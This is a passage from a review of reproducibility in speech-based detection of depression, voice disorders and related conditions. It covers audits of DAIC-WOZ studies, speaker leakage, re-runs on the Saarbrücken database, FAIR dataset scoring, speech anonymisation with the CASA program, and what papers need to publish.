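FEND and SpeechDx report results from their own runs of every model. Another way to check a field is to try to reproduce results that another team has published. This often fails before anyone trains a model, because the original paper leaves out something needed to repeat the work.

### Sixty-six papers on one corpus

Danylenko and Unold (2025), in *Common Pitfalls and Recommendations for Use of Machine Learning*, looked for papers that predict PHQ-8 totals from DAIC-WOZ interviews and report the mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted and true totals. Their search returned 536 records, of which 66 were left to assess after they removed duplicates and papers that did not fit.

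They checked whether each paper explained five things well enough for someone else to rebuild the experiment: the preprocessing, the data split, the model, the training settings and how the final model was chosen. Only five papers explained all of them, and six explained none. On average, papers left out 2.3 of the five. They most often left out the training settings, which were missing from 47 papers.

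Ten of the 66 papers have public code, but nine of those ten failed the assessment of how they described their methods. A reader could probably recover some of the missing details from the code, so more than five of these studies may be repeatable. Four of the five papers that passed have no public code, so repeating those studies means writing the software again.

At least six papers split clips or speaking turns from interviews at random, which put the same participants in both the training and the evaluation data. Another 16 do not describe their split in enough detail to tell whether this happened. The true number is therefore between 6 and 22, or 9% to 33% of the papers.

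Fifty-four papers report a single training run. Only 20 report a score on a separate test set, and most of the rest use the validation set, which many teams also use to decide when to stop training. In their discussion, Danylenko and Unold instead say that 20 papers rely on the validation set alone. But their list of those 20 includes three papers whose test scores they quote, so the validation-only papers are the larger group.

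*The Illusion of Detection*, by Sha, Qualter and colleagues, re-examined 25 studies of depression detection from audio, 20 of which used DAIC-WOZ. It found leakage or a high risk of it in 12, a larger share than in the first audit. The evidence is firm for about eight of these, including one whose code puts the same speakers on both sides of the data split. For two others, the only evidence is that the training and validation curves look suspiciously alike.

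Their tables also give each study's sensitivity and specificity, combined into Youden's J (sensitivity + specificity − 1, so guessing gives 0). The 12 flagged studies average 0.57 and the other 13 average 0.56. Leakage therefore doesn't explain the general level of the published scores, although four of the five highest come from flagged studies. The unflagged studies may have other problems or undetected leaks.

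Sha and colleagues then tried to detect depression in Bridge2AI, a newer collection of recordings from specialty clinics in the United States, with no speaker overlap. Among about 770 people, three kinds of classifier had an average J between 0.01 and 0.08. The classifiers used 11 hand-designed measurements as inputs, so these results are weak evidence about speech foundation models.

### A leak that also damages the model

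Danylenko and Unold ran a leakage experiment on DAIC-WOZ. They held out 20% of the participants as a final test set and ran five-fold cross-validation five times on the rest, splitting the data either by participant or by utterance. Splitting by utterance lets the same speaker appear in both the training and validation data. The audio model was an image-recognition network applied to spectrograms, the text model was RoBERTa (a relative of BERT), and a third model combined them. The table gives the mean absolute error in PHQ-8 points.

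| Input | Validation, new speakers | Validation, shared speakers | Effect of sharing on the final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4.98 | 3.60 | Error rose from 5.00 to 5.37 |
| Transcript | 4.76 | 4.51 | No difference |
| Both | 4.90 | 4.06 | Slightly worse, but within chance |

As in Yeh and colleagues' experiment, sharing speakers across data splits made a weak audio model look good, but it also made the model worse on new people. Training stopped when the validation error stopped falling. With shared speakers, that error kept falling as the network memorised voices, so the network trained for longer and overfitted.

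Danylenko and Unold recommend reporting R² as well as the error:

R² = 1 − (mean squared error / variance of the true totals)

An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 is the score for always predicting the test participants' average total. Without leakage, R² was negative for all three models, and Danylenko and Unold conclude that none of them did better than always predicting the average. This is slightly too harsh on the audio model, because the test average isn't known in advance. Always predicting the training average gave an R² of −0.10 and an error of 5.15 on the final test, while the audio model had −0.06 and 5.00. The difference is tiny, and the model would still be useless in a clinic.

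A program can therefore achieve an error of about 5 without using anything the participants said. The five well-documented papers report errors of 3.66 to 5.42 on the official test set and 3.76 to 5.51 on the validation set. The best result on each set comes from a study that gave its model Ellie's questions as well as the participant's answers.

### Voice disorders: the same methods on the same people

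Researchers have re-run other teams' methods on the Saarbrücken Voice Database, a German collection of recorded vowels and a short sentence from people with and without voice disorders. Published results on it vary widely. In *Meta-Analysis of Voice Disorders Databases and Applied Machine Learning Techniques*, Syed, Rashid and colleagues (2020) found accuracies from 71% to 99.53% for support vector machines alone.

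Huckvale and Buciuleac (2021), in *Automated Detection of Voice Disorder in the Saarbrücken Voice Database*, rebuilt three published systems and tested them with the same disorders, recordings, cross-validation and metric. Their results differed much less than in the original papers, so much of the apparent progress between those papers must have come from the choice of patients, recordings and scoring.

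Re-run scores can also be lower than the originals. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence in Laryngeal Disorders* (Mairesse, Maniaci and colleagues, 2026), a review of 88 studies, reports that Lee and Lee (2024) repeated several published methods on one fixed split of the Saarbrücken data and got unweighted average recall 8 to 15 points below the original figures. The review suggests that the original scores depended on tuning, on how the data were split, or on preprocessing that was not described.

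The size of this drop is uncertain. Mairesse and colleagues give no scores for individual methods, and they report the same range of 8 to 15 points for the effects of relying on a few old databases and of testing only by cross-validation. Three separate effects are unlikely to be exactly the same size, so the range may be a rough summary of the literature.

If a drop of that size is real, an unlucky test set probably doesn't explain it. Huckvale and Buciuleac count 1,853 speakers in the database. With a fifth of them in the test set, a score of 85% would have a 95% interval of about plus or minus four points. But a team that tried many divisions or settings and published the best result could raise its score by more than that, and the score would fall in a repeat without such selection. The repeating team may also have tuned the methods less carefully than the people who invented them. Running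 the new code on the original division, and the original code on the new division, would separate these causes, but fewer than 15% of the studies in the review share their code.

Even a study that uses the whole Saarbrücken database needs to define it, because published speaker counts differ. Huckvale and Buciuleac count 1,002 speakers with disorders and 851 controls, while Mairesse and colleagues list 1,356 and 687. Some patients were also recorded on more than one visit. *Reproducible Machine Learning-based Voice Pathology Detection* (2024) introduces a method that accounts for these repeats. The paper comes with published code and a completed REFORMS checklist, a standard form for reporting machine-learning studies.

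### Getting hold of the recordings

Re-running a published result also requires access to its data. Clinical recordings identify speakers by their voices and often by what they say, so data owners restrict access. USC ICT supplies DAIC-WOZ on request, but many hospital collections never leave the hospital. Public data can also disappear. For example, D-VLOG videos were no longer available to the FEND team.

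Mahapatra and Mahapatra (2025), in *Systematic FAIRness Assessment of Open Voice Biomarker Datasets*, scored 27 public voice datasets, 10 on mental health and 17 on neurodegenerative diseases such as Parkinson's. FAIR stands for findable, accessible, interoperable (in formats that work with other data) and reusable. They checked 41 yes-or-no conditions in 15 groups, such as whether the dataset has a permanent identifier or a clear licence. A group scores 1 if the dataset meets all its conditions, 0 if it meets none and 0.5 otherwise. Each group also has a weight, the average importance of its conditions (4 for essential, 3 for important, 1 for useful), and

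FAIR score = sum of (weight × group score) / sum of weights

Most datasets scored well on findability. Accessibility, interoperability and reusability varied much more, and the weakest points included standard vocabularies and records of where the data came from. Scores declined slightly between 2004 and 2025, but the year explained less than 3% of the variation.

The scoring is coarse. The largest group under "accessible" has eight conditions, and a dataset that meets everything else under that heading scores (0.5 × 3.75 + 3.5 + 1 + 4) / 12.25 = 0.85 whether it meets one or seven of these eight. Mahapatra and Mahapatra also left out datasets that were private, poorly described or unclear about licensing, so the typical clinical corpus is probably harder to reuse than these 27. The score doesn't measure recording quality either, so a corpus could meet all 41 conditions and still have background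 noise that reveals the diagnosis.

### Sharing altered voices

If the recordings no longer identified anyone, hospitals could share more of them. Cui, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-adaptive anonymisation enables privacy-preserving sharing of clinical speech data*, built CASA, a program in which a language model chooses how to disguise the speakers in a given corpus. It has five ways to alter a voice:

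- raising or lowering the pitch by three semitones
- two ways of shifting the resonances of the vocal tract
- converting the speech into another person's voice
- transcribing the speech and having a synthesiser read out the transcript

A second language model finds names, addresses and phone numbers in the transcript, and CASA masks them in the audio. CASA then measures the result and, if the result isn't good enough, tries another method or setting up to seven times.

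Cui and colleagues tested CASA on 14 detection tasks from 11 corpora, including ADReSS, MODMA, NeuroVoz and parts of the Saarbrücken database. They counted a task as a success if balanced accuracy fell by less than three points and a speaker-matching system had an equal error rate of at least 20%. This is the error rate when the system's false-match and false-rejection rates are equal, and 50% is chance level. Where the speech contained private details, CASA also had to find them with an F1 of at least 0.75. CASA succeeded on all 14 tasks, while the best single method succeeded on eight when used for all of them.

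Reading out a transcript keeps the words but discards the original voice, so accuracy on the voice-disorder tasks fell nearly to chance. Accuracy on the depression and dementia tasks was less sensitive to alteration of the speech, probably because more of the evidence is in words and pauses.

CASA's perfect record is partly because it retries until it meets the requirements, while each fixed method had one attempt. A drop of under three points can also come from a single missed patient, because MODMA has 23 depressed participants and missing one more lowers balanced accuracy by 2.2 points.

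If accuracy on the original recordings comes partly from room noise or the microphone, using it as the target will make CASA favour alterations that preserve the noise. Running the silence test before and after anonymisation would show whether this happens.

Some privacy risk remains. An attacker who had trained on speech altered in the same way had an average equal error rate of 33.8%. If this attacker had a voice sample from one patient and searched for that person among 1,000 altered recordings, the shortlist would contain about 338 recordings and would include the patient's about two times out of three. The shortlist alone doesn't identify anyone, but it might when combined with a known age or hospital. The masking also misses some private details, with an F1 of 0.86 on calls to a psychological crisis line.

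When asked about sharing the altered recordings with outside researchers under a data-use agreement, clinicians rated them above 4 out of 5. So anonymisation makes an agreement easier to reach but doesn't replace it. Cui and colleagues have shared one altered corpus, with speech from 1,223 people assessed for suicide risk, although the recipient was a laboratory where some of the team work.

An altered corpus is a new corpus for benchmarking, so nobody can use it to exactly reproduce a score obtained on the original recordings. But if the owner distributes one fixed altered version, everyone who uses it can compare results.

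### What a paper has to publish

Someone with access to the recordings can repeat a result if the paper comes with these six items:

- The participant numbers in each training, validation and test set. A list of numbers reveals little to anyone who doesn't have the corpus.
- The preprocessing code, because a sentence such as "we denoised the audio" leaves too much open.
- The exact version of the pretrained model and the layer used. Two versions of Mistral differed by 11 points on ADReSS.
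- The random seeds and the score for each. In a small experiment by Sha and colleagues, the accuracy of one simple classifier ranged from 0.50 to 0.76 over 50 seeds.
- The rule for choosing the final model and the threshold, including the data used to choose them.
- The prediction for each person.

Pattanayak and colleagues come close to reporting everything needed to re-run their experiments. They name their split files, list speaker numbers, the seed and software versions, and link to their code. The software versions matter because the default settings of one function they use changed between releases. But they trained with only one seed.

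Public code also lets outsiders find mistakes. Pattanayak and colleagues read the code of an earlier study of depression in English and Mandarin and confirmed that it split segments at random without grouping them by speaker. Nobody can check this for the 16 DAIC-WOZ papers with unclear splits. Counting proven leaks therefore partly penalises the teams that were open about their methods.

The table shows what the papers behind the three benchmarks specify for five of the items. These descriptions are not a substitute for releasing the files, because a reader who knows there are five fixed folds still needs to know who is in each.

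| Item | FEND | SpeechDx | Early Parkinson's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is in each set | Unclear for several datasets | Official splits where possible, otherwise its own | Five fixed folds |
| Preprocessing | Speech recognisers named | Steps described | Steps described |
| Models | 28 named models, frozen | 12 named encoders, frozen | Released code of three methods, default settings |
| Seeds | Apparently one run | One run | Five runs, with the spread |
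| Choosing the final version | No rule given | Rule given, but validation data unclear for 13 tasks | Rules given for both model and threshold |

The early Parkinson's benchmark specifies the most, except in its private track, and FEND would be the hardest of the three to repeat.

All three papers report scores for whole test sets. Releasing per-person predictions too would take little effort and would let readers recalculate any metric, try another threshold and compare two models on the people they classify differently, without access to the recordings. Ishikawa and Duke could reconstruct the ANDROIDS result exactly, because another team had released its per-person predictions. The same files from FEND would show which 56 people its E-DAIC scores cover.
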